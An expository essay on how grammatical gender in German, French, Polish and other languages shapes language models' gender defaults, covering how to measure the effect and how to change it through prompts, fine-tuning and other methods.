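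Authorities on French do not all give the same advice. In a 2017 circular, the French prime minister, Édouard Philippe, told ministries not to use inclusive writing in official texts and called the masculine a neutral form. He also asked them to use feminine titles for women, as in *la ministre*, and to write *le candidat ou la candidate* in job notices. The Académie française, which had called such pairs useless in 2002, accepted feminine names for occupations in 2019. Quebec's OQLF goes further and recommends full pairs and neutral wording, with shortened pairs only where space is tight.

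Advocates of inclusive language want writers to do this routinely. The French agency Mots-Clés, which commissioned the Harris Interactive survey on famous writers and presenters, publishes a manual in which it recommends naming both genders, with the raised dot if necessary. The agency bases this advice on fairness and on how words affect readers.

A rule about spelling and a claim about readers need different evidence. The Council's decisions determine whether *Ärzt\*in* is correct in a German school essay, and a pupil who copies the form from a chatbot could lose marks for it. Experiments are needed to find out whether readers of *Ärzte* think of women. The Academia's position contains both kinds of statement. The Academia is right that Spanish allows *los ciudadanos* to include women, but that doesn't show how readily readers include them. Advocates can make the opposite mistake by treating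 evidence that a form makes readers think of women as proof that schools should teach it. Schools also have to consider how easily pupils can learn the form and read it aloud.

The spelling dispute has limited relevance to the doctor story because a model's choice of spelling doesn't determine the gender of its doctors. A model can follow the strictest language authority and still make half of its doctors women, since *Ärztin* is standard German and *une médecin* is ordinary French in Quebec. It could also write *Ärzt\*innen* throughout a story whose only named doctors are men.

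### Which distribution to aim for

A model can be consistent across languages at any share of women, so the developer still has to choose a share. An even split, which Friedrich and colleagues used to score image generators, is the simplest target because it is the same in every language and needs no statistics. But it makes half of all midwives men, which would look strange in a picture of a real maternity ward, and it gives nonbinary people no share unless someone sets one.

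Using real workforce shares avoids the strange maternity ward, but someone has to choose which workforce to use. If women are 40% of doctors in one country and 60% in another, a model that followed both figures would break the same-readings standard by design. It would also have to infer the country from the language, which doesn't work for Spanish because many countries speak it. A story set in 1900 would need different figures again, and there are no reliable figures for spies. Workforce shares make most sense when the output is meant to depict an actual workforce, as in an illustration for a report on hospital staff. Even there, the model has to vary its answers, because always picking the more common gender would show a profession that is 60% female as having no men.

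The remaining option is to leave gender out. This works well for advice and job advertisements, and in Finnish it takes no extra effort. It is awkward in a long German story, and a generated photograph of a face will almost inevitably suggest a gender. Readers may still assume a gender when the text gives none. Finnish and Turkish readers, for example, tend to take genderless pronouns to refer to men. Finkley and colleagues' objection to neutral animals also applies, because if the model drops gender mainly where it might have written about a woman, female characters disappear.

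A developer still has to make the choice when training a model towards the most common answer across languages. Resck and colleagues use this method, which is reasonable if the aim is agreement on questions without a correct answer. But if a model wrote about a male doctor in six languages out of eight, the method would teach it to do so in the other two.

For a story that leaves the doctor's gender open, an even split between men and women in ordinary language seems the best default. Fiction doesn't have to match employment figures, and an even split doesn't require the model to guess where the user lives. A German user who writes *einen Arzt* is a harder case, and a moderate lean towards men would be defensible. The size of that lean should depend on how many of these users mean a man, which a developer could find out by asking a sample of them.

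## How to test for an effect of grammatical gender

To find out whether a model writes about male doctors because a German user typed *einen Arzt*, a researcher needs to know what the model would have written without the masculine noun. The researcher can test this by changing the wording within each language, then comparing how much the model's output changes in each. Comparing German output directly with English output can't show the noun's effect, since the languages differ in more than grammar.

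Researchers have carried out parts of this test. Böckling and colleagues compared images generated from two German wordings but used only one English wording, so they couldn't measure how much rewording matters when no masculine noun is involved. Friedrich and colleagues used nouns and paraphrases in nine languages, but their main score doesn't measure whether a change favours men or women. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison for stories.

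### Choosing the roles

The test needs some roles that people associate with men, some with women and some in between. If all the roles were like plumber, most of the model's outputs would already describe men, so a masculine noun could do little to increase their share.

Misersky, Gygax and colleagues (2013) provide suitable ratings in *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns*. They asked 1,408 students, across seven languages, to estimate the percentages of women and men in groups such as firefighters. The questionnaire covered up to 422 nouns per language. In languages with gendered nouns, it showed both the masculine and feminine forms, because the masculine alone can lead people to overestimate the share of men. If the ratings were based on the masculine alone, a German role that looked balanced might be one that people associate with women.

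Gabriel, Kim and colleagues (2023) added Chinese, Finnish and Russian in a data set also called *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns*. Students' rankings of the roles were similar across these three languages (correlations of 0.80 to 0.84), so one list can serve several languages. Most of the students were women, and the Finnish ratings date from 2015, so the ratings are better for sorting roles into broad groups than as exact figures.

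The gender people associate with an individual role can still differ a lot between countries. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in four countries. Respondents in the United States strongly associated secretaries with women, while those in India associated them with men. A researcher should leave out such roles or analyse them separately.

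### Wording the requests

Each role needs two requests per language, one with the ordinary noun and one with a neutral paraphrase.

| Language | Ordinary noun | Neutral paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| German | Schreib eine Kurzgeschichte über einen Arzt. | Schreib eine Kurzgeschichte über eine Person, die Kranke behandelt. |
| English | Write a short story about a doctor. | Write a short story about a person who treats patients. |

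The German paraphrase uses *Kranke* ("sick people") because the more obvious *Patienten* is itself a masculine noun. Native speakers should look for such details, and more than one should check each request. For the role nouns in their questionnaire, Gabriel and colleagues had a second translator check each translation independently, and the two translators then settled their disagreements. Their translators were also told to prefer forms that don't mark gender. Here, that instruction should apply only to the paraphrases, because the other version should use the noun that most German speakers would type. Roles whose ordinary noun is feminine, such as *Hebamme* ("midwife"), don't belong in the main comparison.

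A paraphrase can also suggest a different job. "A person who treats patients" could be a physiotherapist, and people may associate physiotherapists with women more than they do doctors. If the German and English paraphrases are equally vague, this effect largely cancels out when the languages are compared. One way to check is to show native speakers only the paraphrase, ask them to name the job, and keep the roles for which the answers are similar in both languages.

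The grammatical gender of the paraphrase is harder to deal with. *Person* is feminine, so a drop in male doctors could come from removing a masculine noun, adding a feminine one, or both. A second German paraphrase, *über einen Menschen, der Kranke behandelt*, uses the masculine *Mensch* ("human being"). If 50% of the doctors are men with *Person* and 60% with *Mensch*, the 10-point difference probably comes from the paraphrase's grammatical gender. The average, 55%, is a fairer point of comparison than either figure alone. The difference itself is also informative, because *Mensch* has no feminine counterpart that the user could have chosen instead.

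### Collecting and coding the answers

The researcher should send each request many times, always in a new conversation, and record the exact version of the model. At temperature 0, which many researchers use to make their results reproducible, a model tends to repeat itself, and 20 nearly identical stories provide little more evidence than one.

Coders then record the form and the reading separately. They can code the reading as male, female, several genders, neutral (including stories that never specify a gender) or a question back to the user. The examples below are invented.

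| Answer | Form | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| *Der Arzt zog seinen Mantel an.* ("The doctor put on his coat.") | Masculine | Neutral |
| *Der Arzt hieß Thomas.* ("The doctor was called Thomas.") | Masculine | Male |
| *Der Arzt hieß Anna.* ("The doctor was called Anna.") | Masculine | Female |
| *Anna und Thomas waren Ärzte.* ("Anna and Thomas were doctors.") | Masculine | Several genders |
| *Die Person zog ihren Mantel an.* ("The person put on their coat.") | Feminine | Neutral |
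| "The doctor put on his coat." | None | Male |
| "Should the doctor be a man or a woman?" | None | Question back |

The first and sixth rows describe the same event but receive different codes, because German *seinen* has to agree with the masculine noun *Arzt*, while English grammar doesn't require "his". German stories would therefore be coded "neutral" more often than English ones, even if the model assumed a man in both. Asking for the character's first name in every request would reduce this problem and also make Finnish stories easier to code. Native speakers should code the names, since Andrea is usually a woman's name in Germany and a man's name in Italy.

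The code for questions is useful because models may ask for more information instead of answering, as they sometimes did in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) when they had to recommend jobs to people. If a model is asked for a story about a doctor, a question about the doctor's gender would be a sensible, if slightly tedious, reply. A coder who discarded it as a failure would lose the evidence that the model asked rather than assumed.

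Software can do much of the coding, but people need to check a sample in every language because its labels can be unreliable. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used software to identify the main character's gender in texts by 12 models. It agreed with human raters in 91% of English cases, 83% of French and 82% of Chinese. If the software's errors favour one gender, a difference in accuracy between languages could look like an effect of grammar.

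A further difficulty is that software that labels characters' gender in French stories may detect grammatical agreement when the researcher wants to know whether a character is understood as male or female. Feng and colleagues deleted the characters' names and openly gendered words, then trained a classifier to guess the recorded gender from what remained. In English and Chinese it did much worse than before the deletions, but in French it was still almost perfect, evidently because adjectives and participles still agreed with the character.

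### Calculating the effect

In each language, the effect of the noun is the share of male readings with the noun minus the share with the paraphrase. The effect of grammar is then the difference between the languages' effects, which statisticians call a difference in differences:

*D* = (noun − paraphrase in German) − (noun − paraphrase in English)

Here is an invented example.

| Language | Male with the noun | Male with the paraphrase | Effect of the noun |
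|---|---|---|---|
| German | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| English | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Difference | | | **17 points** |

In English, using a job title instead of a description of the same work raises the share of men by 8 points. Grammatical gender can't be the cause, because "doctor" isn't a masculine noun. German job titles presumably have the same effect, so the masculine doesn't account for all 25 points in German. Subtracting the English effect leaves 17.

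Answers without a clear gender can distort these shares. Suppose the noun leads to 60 male, 30 female and 10 neutral stories out of 100, and the paraphrase to 40 male, 20 female and 40 neutral ones. The male share falls by 20 points, but only because the model avoids gender more often. Men still outnumber women two to one. A researcher should therefore report the male share of both all answers and gendered answers. Kazemi and colleagues did something similar by keeping answers without a gender in their main analysis and dropping them in a second one.

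Percentage points can also mislead when the starting shares are very different. A rise in the share of male doctors from 90% to 98% is 8 points, and a rise from 50% to 62% is 12. But the first raises the odds of a male doctor more than fivefold (from 9 to 49), while the second raises them by about 60%. If the effect is larger in one language when measured in points and in another when measured in odds, the result depends on the choice of scale.

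### How many answers and how many roles

Each of the four shares is an estimate, so *D* would rarely be exactly zero even if grammar had no effect. If all answers are independent, the standard error of *D* is

√(Σ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the male share for one wording in one language and *n* is the number of answers behind it. With 400 answers for each of the four shares in the example, this is √(0.897/400), or about 4.7 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 9 points, so the true difference probably lies between 8 and 26.

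That margin is too narrow if the effect varies between roles. The masculine might add many men among nurses and almost none among plumbers, so the result would depend on which roles the researcher chose. If the 400 answers come from 20 roles with 20 answers each, and the true difference varies between roles with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin grows to about 14 points. Spreading the same 400 answers over 40 roles, with 10 answers each, would reduce it to about 12, so adding roles is more useful than repeating the same ones.

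The simplest way to allow for this is to calculate *D* separately for each role and treat each result as one data point. For the same reason, Kazemi and colleagues used a regression that groups errors by role.

### Culture

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that the language of a question affects the cultural context a model draws on, even for general requests for advice. Switching a story request from English to German may therefore move the story from an American hospital to a German one, as well as changing the grammar.

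Someone who tests only Hindi and English might well mistake a difference between them for an effect of Hindi grammar, as results from Kazemi and colleagues show. They compared eight models' answers about who usually does a job with the characters the models created in scripts and other media. The characters included more men than the answers implied. This shift toward men was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant when English prompts asked about people from India, Kenya or Nigeria. Hindi has masculine and feminine nouns, but Swahili and Yoruba do not, and neither has separate words for "he" and "she". Hausa, the other local language in the study, does have masculine and feminine nouns, but the paper doesn't list it among the languages with a significant shift.

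Comparing a job title with a description of the same work in the same language removes any cultural bias that affects both wordings equally. If German texts contain more male characters, the share of men rises for both wordings and the difference between them stays the same. The comparison does not remove the bias if German culture associates job titles with men more strongly than descriptions of the work.

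Another control is to set every story in the same place. The doctor requests, for example, could name Zurich in both German and English. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) used four conditions to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of a country named in the prompt. Naming a place may only partly work, because the prompt's language may outweigh it. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, traced the internal paths a model used to answer questions about different countries. The paths overlapped more for questions about two countries in the same language than for questions about one country in two languages.

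The best way to avoid mistaking a cultural difference for an effect of grammar is to test several languages with masculine and feminine nouns, such as German, French and Hindi, against several without them, such as English, Finnish and Swahili. A cultural explanation would then have to fit all of them. Using several comparison languages also makes the result less likely to depend on a peculiarity of English. In image prompts, Saeed and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects of grammatical gender when they used Chinese for comparison instead of English.

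### Translation and weak language skill

Even careful native speakers may choose words with different associations, so several people should translate each request independently, and the researcher should calculate the effect for each version. If the effect appears in only some translators' versions, grammar is an unlikely cause.

A model that understands a language poorly may miss the paraphrase, ignore the noun or default to a male character. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) deals with a similar problem in tests of cultural knowledge. It estimates how much worse a model does in a local language on questions unrelated to culture, then allows for this gap on questions about local culture. After this adjustment, the local language helped in nearly every combination of 13 places and about 80 models, including many where the raw scores were higher in English.

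For the doctor story, the researcher can check the model with requests that state the gender, such as *über eine Ärztin* or "about a female doctor". A competent model should write about a woman nearly every time. If it does so in 99% of English stories but only 80% of Finnish ones, its Finnish results are weak evidence of its default readings. The researcher should also include requests for a male doctor, because a model that always writes about women would pass the first check.

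### The language a model reasons in

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and may do so in English whatever language the user writes in. A model may then translate *einen Arzt* as "a doctor" before it begins the story, losing the masculine gender. A test that records only the language of the request would miss this.

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, a study of moral judgment, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the input language and the reasoning language separately. They gave nine models dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to reason in English or Chinese, which makes four combinations. The usual test covers only the two in which the languages match. They took 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly and 1,048 from a Chinese collection.

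On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved the share of guilty verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the dilemma moved it by 3.5. The Chinese collection gave similar figures, 6.9 and 3.3. The effect of the reasoning language also stayed about twice as large when the researchers replaced their AI translations of the Reddit dilemmas with Google Translate's.

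The exact ratio is doubtful. Applying the paper's formula to the rates it publishes for each model still gives the reasoning language a larger effect than the language of the dilemma, by 11.3 points to 7.2 for the Reddit dilemmas and 6.2 to 2.0 for the Chinese ones. But changing the language of the dilemma reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, and clearly more for some models. Many of those reversals must have cancelled out in the overall rates.

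Li and colleagues could control only the reasoning that the models wrote down, not their internal computation. When the nine models had to reason in English about a Chinese dilemma, compliance ranged from 0% to 97%, and two other models could not reason in Chinese at all. The instruction also told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker. This would be a bigger problem in German, because the usual word for a native speaker, *Muttersprachler*, is masculine. The instruction *Denke auf Deutsch* ("Think in German") avoids both the assigned identity and the masculine noun.

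For the doctor example, this design would test German and English requests, each with German and English reasoning, and keep the language of the story fixed. If the German noun adds 25 points with German reasoning but only 8 with English reasoning, most of the effect depends on the model reasoning in German. Researchers could also send the German request but ask for an English story. The model would still read *einen Arzt* but would not need German forms to write about the doctor, and coders could use "he" and "she" as evidence of the gender it assumed.

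### Why one template is not enough

A template is a request with a slot for the role, such as "Write a short story about a …". An effect that appears with one template may disappear with another, even when the added words have nothing to do with the person.

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested this with 360 English sentences and five models. In one sentence, a mechanic calls a customer to say that BLANK has completed the repair, and the model must replace BLANK with "he" or "she". The researchers then added a sentence before it, in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" or "his" car will be ready in the morning. The added pronoun refers to the customer, so it gives no information about the mechanic. They collected at least 200 valid answers per setting.

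The customer's pronoun affected whether the models chose "he" or "she" for the mechanic in all five models. "Her" made "she" more likely, and this shift was larger than the shift towards "he" after "his". Unrelated sentences, such as one saying that the sky is blue, generally had much less effect. Without an added sentence, four of the five models followed gender stereotypes to some degree. Adding a sentence removed the correlation with stereotypes in almost every case, and in most models the irrelevant pronoun became the best predictor of the answer. The order in which the prompt listed "he" and "she" also mattered, so the researchers used each order half of the time.

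The models may not have identified the pronoun as irrelevant. In a separate check, the researchers asked them which of the two people BLANK referred to, and the models answered correctly only 45% to 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If a model confuses the mechanic with the customer, that could explain why it reuses "her". This weakens the conclusion that models ignore context they understand, but it doesn't make a single sentence a better way to measure a model's default.

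Kumar and colleagues also report that in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the dependence went beyond a general tendency to repeat the earlier pronoun. This result is less secure because the formula printed in the paper multiplies the two pronouns' separate probabilities, so its score can never be positive. The calculation must have used something else, presumably their joint probability.

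The experiment was in English only. The problem could be worse in German, because an ordinary request contains more gendered words. An English user can ask for a story "for my teacher" without revealing the teacher's gender, but a German user has to write *für meinen Lehrer* or *für meine Lehrerin*. A researcher who uses such a template should make the teacher a man in half of the German requests and a woman in the other half.

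The kind of text also affects the result. Feng and colleagues compared news reports, stories and simple sentence completions for 18 occupations. In French stories, male characters outnumbered female ones by more than 40 percentage points, but in French news reports women outnumbered men. A researcher who tested only one of these would have missed that the lean changes direction. The study didn't test gender-neutral paraphrases, so it can't show whether masculine nouns caused the male lean in the stories.

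A test therefore needs at least several templates for each kind of text. Kazemi and colleagues used five wordings for each of five kinds of media. The researcher should report the effect for each template as well as the average, and should repeat the test with several models. In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Qwen's pattern of bias was similar across most pairs of languages, while Llama's pattern in English had little in common with its patterns in several other languages.

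### How much answers vary between languages anyway

A result of 17 points is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how much models' answers vary between languages on other subjects. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, using the government's official summaries in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The table shows five of the eight models compared.

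| Model | Same answer in all four languages | Lowest and highest share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 46%, 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 46%, 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6%, 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 54%, 94% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17%, 82% |

All four languages have masculine and feminine nouns, and the referendums covered subjects such as taxes, energy and health care. But Llama's share of yes votes ranged from 65% in German to 94% in Italian. A model can therefore produce a gap this large between two languages that both have grammatical gender, so a similar gap between German and English doctor stories would not by itself show that grammar caused it.

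The agreement percentages need some care. Grok voted no on nearly everything, so its answers would match in all four languages about 61% of the time by chance. Mistral refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, and Barmettler left refusals out of the comparison. If refusals counted as no votes, Mistral's share of yes votes in Romansh would be about 48% instead of 82%.

The differences didn't follow the real voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland, although 48 votes are too few to rule out a modest link. Uneven skill in the four languages is a more likely explanation. The language hardly mattered for GPT-5.4 and Claude, so a 17-point effect would be easier to detect in those models than in Mistral.

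### Which results would show an effect of grammar

The same 80% of male doctors in German can have several causes, as these invented results show.

| German noun, paraphrase | English noun, paraphrase | *D* | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 55% | 60%, 52% | 17 | The masculine noun, if the controls agree |
| 80%, 72% | 60%, 52% | 0 | More men in German whatever the wording |
| 80%, 55% | 77%, 52% | 0 | Job titles suggest men in both languages |

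The first pattern would be convincing if the margin excluded zero after allowing for differences between roles, and if the effect appeared with most templates, in several models and in most of the languages with gendered nouns. The effect should also persist when all the stories are set in the same city, and the models should follow requests that state a gender. An effect in German alone would more likely reflect something about German texts or the translation.

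A difference in grammatical form wouldn't be enough to show an effect on what a model assumes. If a model writes *der Arzt* in every German story but calls half of these doctors Anna, the masculine has affected its grammar but not its assumption about the person. A result near zero also wouldn't rule out a sizeable effect if the margin of error were 14 points.

A clear effect would not prove that the model made a mistake, because some users who type *einen Arzt* mean a man. If 30% of them do, and the model should otherwise write about men and women equally often, that alone would justify 15 of the 17 points.

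## Changing the default with instructions and training

A developer can try to change a model's default by adding instructions to every request or by training the model further. Instructions are quick to write and easy to remove. Training takes far more work, but afterwards requests don't have to include the instructions. Either method may change only the grammatical form of the output, not the gender the model assumes by default.

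### Guidelines for 42 languages and dialects

The widest test of instructions is *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025), by Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft. They took the advice on inclusive writing from a style guide covering 42 languages and dialects and asked ten native speakers of each how much they agreed with it. The average rating was 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

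| Language | Agreement | An objection from speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7 | Some readers will resist singular "they" |
| Russian | 4.5 | Plural pronouns for one person sound unnatural |
| Croatian | 3.9 | The changes don't fit the language |
| German (Germany, Switzerland) | 3.7 and 3.8 | The gender star is not standard spelling |
| Hebrew | 3.4 | Dots and dashes inside words disturb reading |

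One Croatian speaker compared the task to fitting "a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson". With ten people per language, small differences in the ratings mean little. About three quarters of the participants had training in linguistics, so ordinary users might react differently.

The researchers then revised the guidelines. German speakers had disagreed most about the star, which some wanted and others rejected as non-standard. Under the revised German guideline, the model should use the star sparingly, and only when the user has already used it. Otherwise it should prefer neutral words, such as those ending in *-kraft* or *-personal*.

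This compromise leaves a gap where no neutral word exists. Under the guideline, the model must then use a star instead of the masculine alone or a pair of nouns, but it can't use a star if the user has never typed one. Taken literally, the guideline leaves no way to write *Arzt* in a story about one doctor. The speakers also rated only the original advice, so their ratings don't show whether people liked the revised version better.

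### Meeting summaries with and without the guidelines

To test the guidelines, the researchers had GPT-4o write 20 meeting transcripts in each language. In one scenario, a man, a woman and a person whose gender isn't readily apparent discuss the launch of a soap brand. Native speakers corrected the transcripts, and GPT-4o summarised each one with and without the guideline for its language. Three native speakers per language then judged the summaries in 27 of the languages.

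| Native speakers' judgment | Without guidelines | With guidelines | Languages that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary assumes a gender that the transcript leaves open | 70% | 24% | 96% |
| Summary gives someone the wrong gender | 26% | 14% | 54% |
| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 65% |

The guidelines increased the number of wrong genders in some languages, though they did not make the summaries worse overall. The increase was largest in Russian, where speakers had rated the advice 4.5, so people can evidently agree with a guideline that a model applies badly. The smaller increases in Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian are less certain, because with 20 transcripts per language, one summary changes the result by 5 percentage points.

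The drop from 70% to 24% probably overstates what the guidelines would achieve elsewhere. In both conditions, the prompt told GPT-4o to begin by naming all participants and specifying their gender, which comes close to asking it to assume a gender for anyone whose gender is unclear. A summariser without this instruction would probably make fewer assumptions, leaving less for the guidelines to correct.

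The prompt with the guidelines also contained a general sentence telling the model to avoid gender mistakes and assumptions. The researchers did not test that sentence alone, so it is unclear from their results how much the advice for each language added. This matters to developers because the general sentence takes almost no effort to add, while the advice required ten native speakers per language.

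The score also mixes grammatical form with the model's interpretation of gender, since a judge could count both the label "male" and a conventional masculine noun in a German summary as an assumption.

### When a model is the judge

Sitaram and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the summaries and compared its judgments with the majority judgment of the native speakers. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 1 is complete agreement), was 0.42 for gender assumptions but only 0.14 for wrong genders. The native speakers agreed with one another much more, averaging 0.75 across all the measures.

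In Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, GPT-4o reported fewer wrong genders when the guidelines were used, but native speakers found more. A developer who relied on GPT-4o's judgments would have adopted a Russian guideline that made the problem worse. For quality, kappa was 0.03, partly because nearly all the summaries scored close to the maximum. When scores hardly vary, kappa can be low even if two judges mostly give the same score.

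### A system prompt for German

*Tackling the Generic Masculine* (Schmidt and Hess, 2026) tested Mistral 7B with 150 German prompts, which covered 50 situations with a masculine, a feminine and a neutral noun for each. An English equivalent would be asking about the daily tasks of an actor, an actress and a performer. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each answer was masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed. "Mixed" covered pairs of nouns and spellings such as *Lehrer\*innen* ("teachers").

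Mistral then answered again with instructions in the system prompt to avoid the generic masculine, prefer plurals like *Studierende* ("students", literally "those studying"), and use as many female first names as male ones where names were needed. Neutral and mixed answers rose from 12% to 42%, while answers in the same form as the prompt fell from 47% to 24%.

Schmidt and Hess expected this trade-off, but the second figure combines a desirable change with an undesirable one. A neutral answer may be what the developer wants when a user asks what actors do all day and types the masculine *Schauspieler*, but if the user asks about *eine Schauspielerin*, it drops the information that the person is a woman. Separate results for the masculine and feminine prompts would show how often each happened.

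The 24% is also surprisingly low. A model that ignored the prompts and made every answer neutral would still get 33%, by matching the 50 neutral prompts. The score is probably low partly because mixed answers can't match any of the three kinds of prompt.

When the judge classified the same answers twice, 99% of its labels were identical. It is therefore consistent, but it could be repeating the same mistakes. The researchers checked the results for plausibility but did not report how often the judge's labels matched human ones. Recognising a German noun ending is easier than deciding whether a summary has given somebody the wrong gender, so agreement may not be as low here as in the Microsoft test.

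The instruction about first names could well have changed who appears in the answers, but the score measures only form, not names. *Studierende* is also neutral only in the plural. A single student is still *der* or *die Studierende*, so the recommended forms offer little help with a story about a single doctor.

### Training on inclusive Polish

*Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) trained models on examples of gender-inclusive Polish instead of telling them what to avoid. Linguists rewrote passages from sources such as laws, parliamentary debates and the national corpus of Polish. They replaced generic masculines with pairs of masculine and feminine forms, shortened versions of those pairs, or neutral wording, and kept masculine nouns that referred to men. The researchers used about 23,500 examples to train seven open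 models and another 5,278 to test them. Their training method, LoRA, adjusts a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged.

In Polish, an inclusive form can require double endings on the adjective and verb as well as the noun. For example, "This year's Oscar winners posed on the red carpet" can become *Tegoroczn\*i/e laurea\*ci/tki Oscarów pozowa\*li/ły na czerwonym dywanie*, which seems very hard to read aloud.

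The researchers compared the words each model added with the words the linguists had added. Precision is the share of the model's additions that were correct, and recall is the share of the required additions that the model made. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best results came from Bielik-11B, a Polish model.

| Bielik-11B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
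|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Untrained, with a detailed system prompt | 1.7% | 15.3% | 3.1% |
| Trained | 72.7% | 65.1% | 68.7% |
| Trained with the system prompt | 58.7% | 59.2% | 59.0% |

The rise from 3% to 69% exaggerates how poorly the system prompt worked without training. The untrained model's precision and recall imply that it added almost 890 words for every 100 the linguists required, and that about 15 of the added words were correct. It must have rewritten or padded the passages heavily, although the prompt forbade paraphrasing. Recall is a fairer measure of whether the model produced the right forms, and training raised it from 15% to 65%.

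Even recall depends on which wording the linguists preferred. If they wrote a pair of nouns and the model used a neutral phrase, the model got credit only if a second accepted version of the passage contained that phrase. Training on thousands of the linguists' examples teaches a model to make the same choices.

The trained model still missed about a third of the required words. Training also slightly reduced general knowledge. Bielik's accuracy on a large set of Polish exam-style questions fell from 56.6% to 55.7% after it learned to rewrite texts, and to 55.9% after similar training for translation.

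The effect on translation was larger. Wróblewska and Żuk measured this with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. Bielik's score for translating inclusive Polish into English rose from 48 to between 55 and 58, depending on the training. Its score for translating English into inclusive Polish, which requires choosing how to mark gender, fell from 41 to 34 or lower. A larger training set did not bring that score back up on the same test.

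Some of this drop could come from notation. If the reference spells out both the masculine and feminine forms and the model abbreviates the pair, the overlap falls even though both versions are inclusive. But a human evaluator rated a sample of Bielik's Polish translations from 1 to 5. Those with the lowest BLEU scores averaged 3.6 for inclusive language and only 1.3 for completeness, so a translation can evidently use inclusive forms while leaving out much of the text.

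The researchers did not ask Polish readers what they thought of the results, but they expect readers to find pairs more acceptable than strongly neutral phrases such as *osoba studencka* ("a student person"). They left out nonbinary forms because these are not yet standard. They also tested only rewriting and translation, so it is unknown whether the trained Bielik would make the character a woman more often if asked for a story about a *lekarz* (masculine, "doctor").

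### Telling a model whom to write about

A developer can also give instructions about the characters themselves. Kazemi and colleagues asked their eight models to create characters for 22 occupations and household tasks. In separate instructions, they asked for balanced representation, told the models not to default to a male protagonist, or asked them to match the country's real demographics.

The first two instructions made all but one of the eight models overshoot towards women. With GPT-5.1, the newest model, the correlation between the characters' gender and local people's answers about who does each job fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with one instruction and −0.09 with the other. The instruction to match real demographics did not cause overshooting, but it did not reliably improve the results either.

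A lower correlation is a drawback only if the model is supposed to match the survey. If a model made half of the characters women in every role, the correlation would disappear, because the share of women would no longer vary between roles. By that standard, GPT-5.1's −0.09 could be a success. Its −0.22 suggests a slight reversal, with women appearing more often in roles that people associate with men.

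The researchers seem to have tested the instructions only in English, where the male lean had been small except in the US prompts. The same instruction might overshoot less in Hindi or Yoruba, where the lean was larger. They also didn't test an unrelated instruction as a control, so some of the change could come from adding any sentence to the prompt.

Another approach is to intervene inside the model. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for neurons that respond mostly to masculine, feminine or neutral English sentences. Switching off the neurons for the two unwanted categories while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 rewrote sentences steered the wording towards the third. The request already named the desired form, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would assume when a request leaves gender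 open. German would probably be harder to steer this way because its articles and adjectives also mark gender.

### Asking the user

Asking users which gendered form to use works best when the answer applies to later messages too. A Hebrew tutoring app, for example, can ask a student once whether to use *ktov* or *kitvi*, the masculine and feminine forms of the command "write."

Asking the user about gender works badly for a meeting summary, because the person who requests the summary may not know a colleague's gender. If the software sends summaries automatically, there is nobody to ask. Frequent questions may also seem strange. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that in dialogues about arranging blocks, people hardly ever asked directly about ambiguous wording, although a language model sometimes did.

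### Offering several versions

*Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) describes a system that offers three translations, one with only female pronouns, one with only male pronouns and one with neutral ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the neutral version, and simple rules turned it into the other two.

When a sentence mentions two people, all three versions can be wrong. Turkish *O onu seviyor* means that one person loves another. The system would offer "She loves her", "He loves him" and "They love them", but the user may have meant "She loves him". The system was built for sentences in which everyone has the same gender, and the user may not know that.

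### Following the user's wording

Under the German guideline, the model follows the user's style on the gender star. This lets people who like the star keep it without imposing it on those who dislike it. The approach fails when the model can't continue the user's style.

In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) had seven models choose a German pronoun for a person already mentioned. The options were *er* ("he"), *sie* ("she") and two newer gender-neutral pronouns, *xier* and *en*. After masculine and feminine nouns, the models almost always chose the matching pronoun. After neutral forms such as *dier Tierarzt\*in* ("the vet"), they almost never chose a neutral pronoun unless an earlier sentence had used one.

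A user could therefore begin with a gender star and have the model call the vet *er* or *sie* in the next sentence. Supplying the pronoun helps, but only in simple text. When the researchers added a sentence about another person, all the models made more mistakes, mostly by repeating that person's pronoun. The test may exaggerate the problem in ordinary writing, because it did not let the models repeat the noun instead of using a pronoun.

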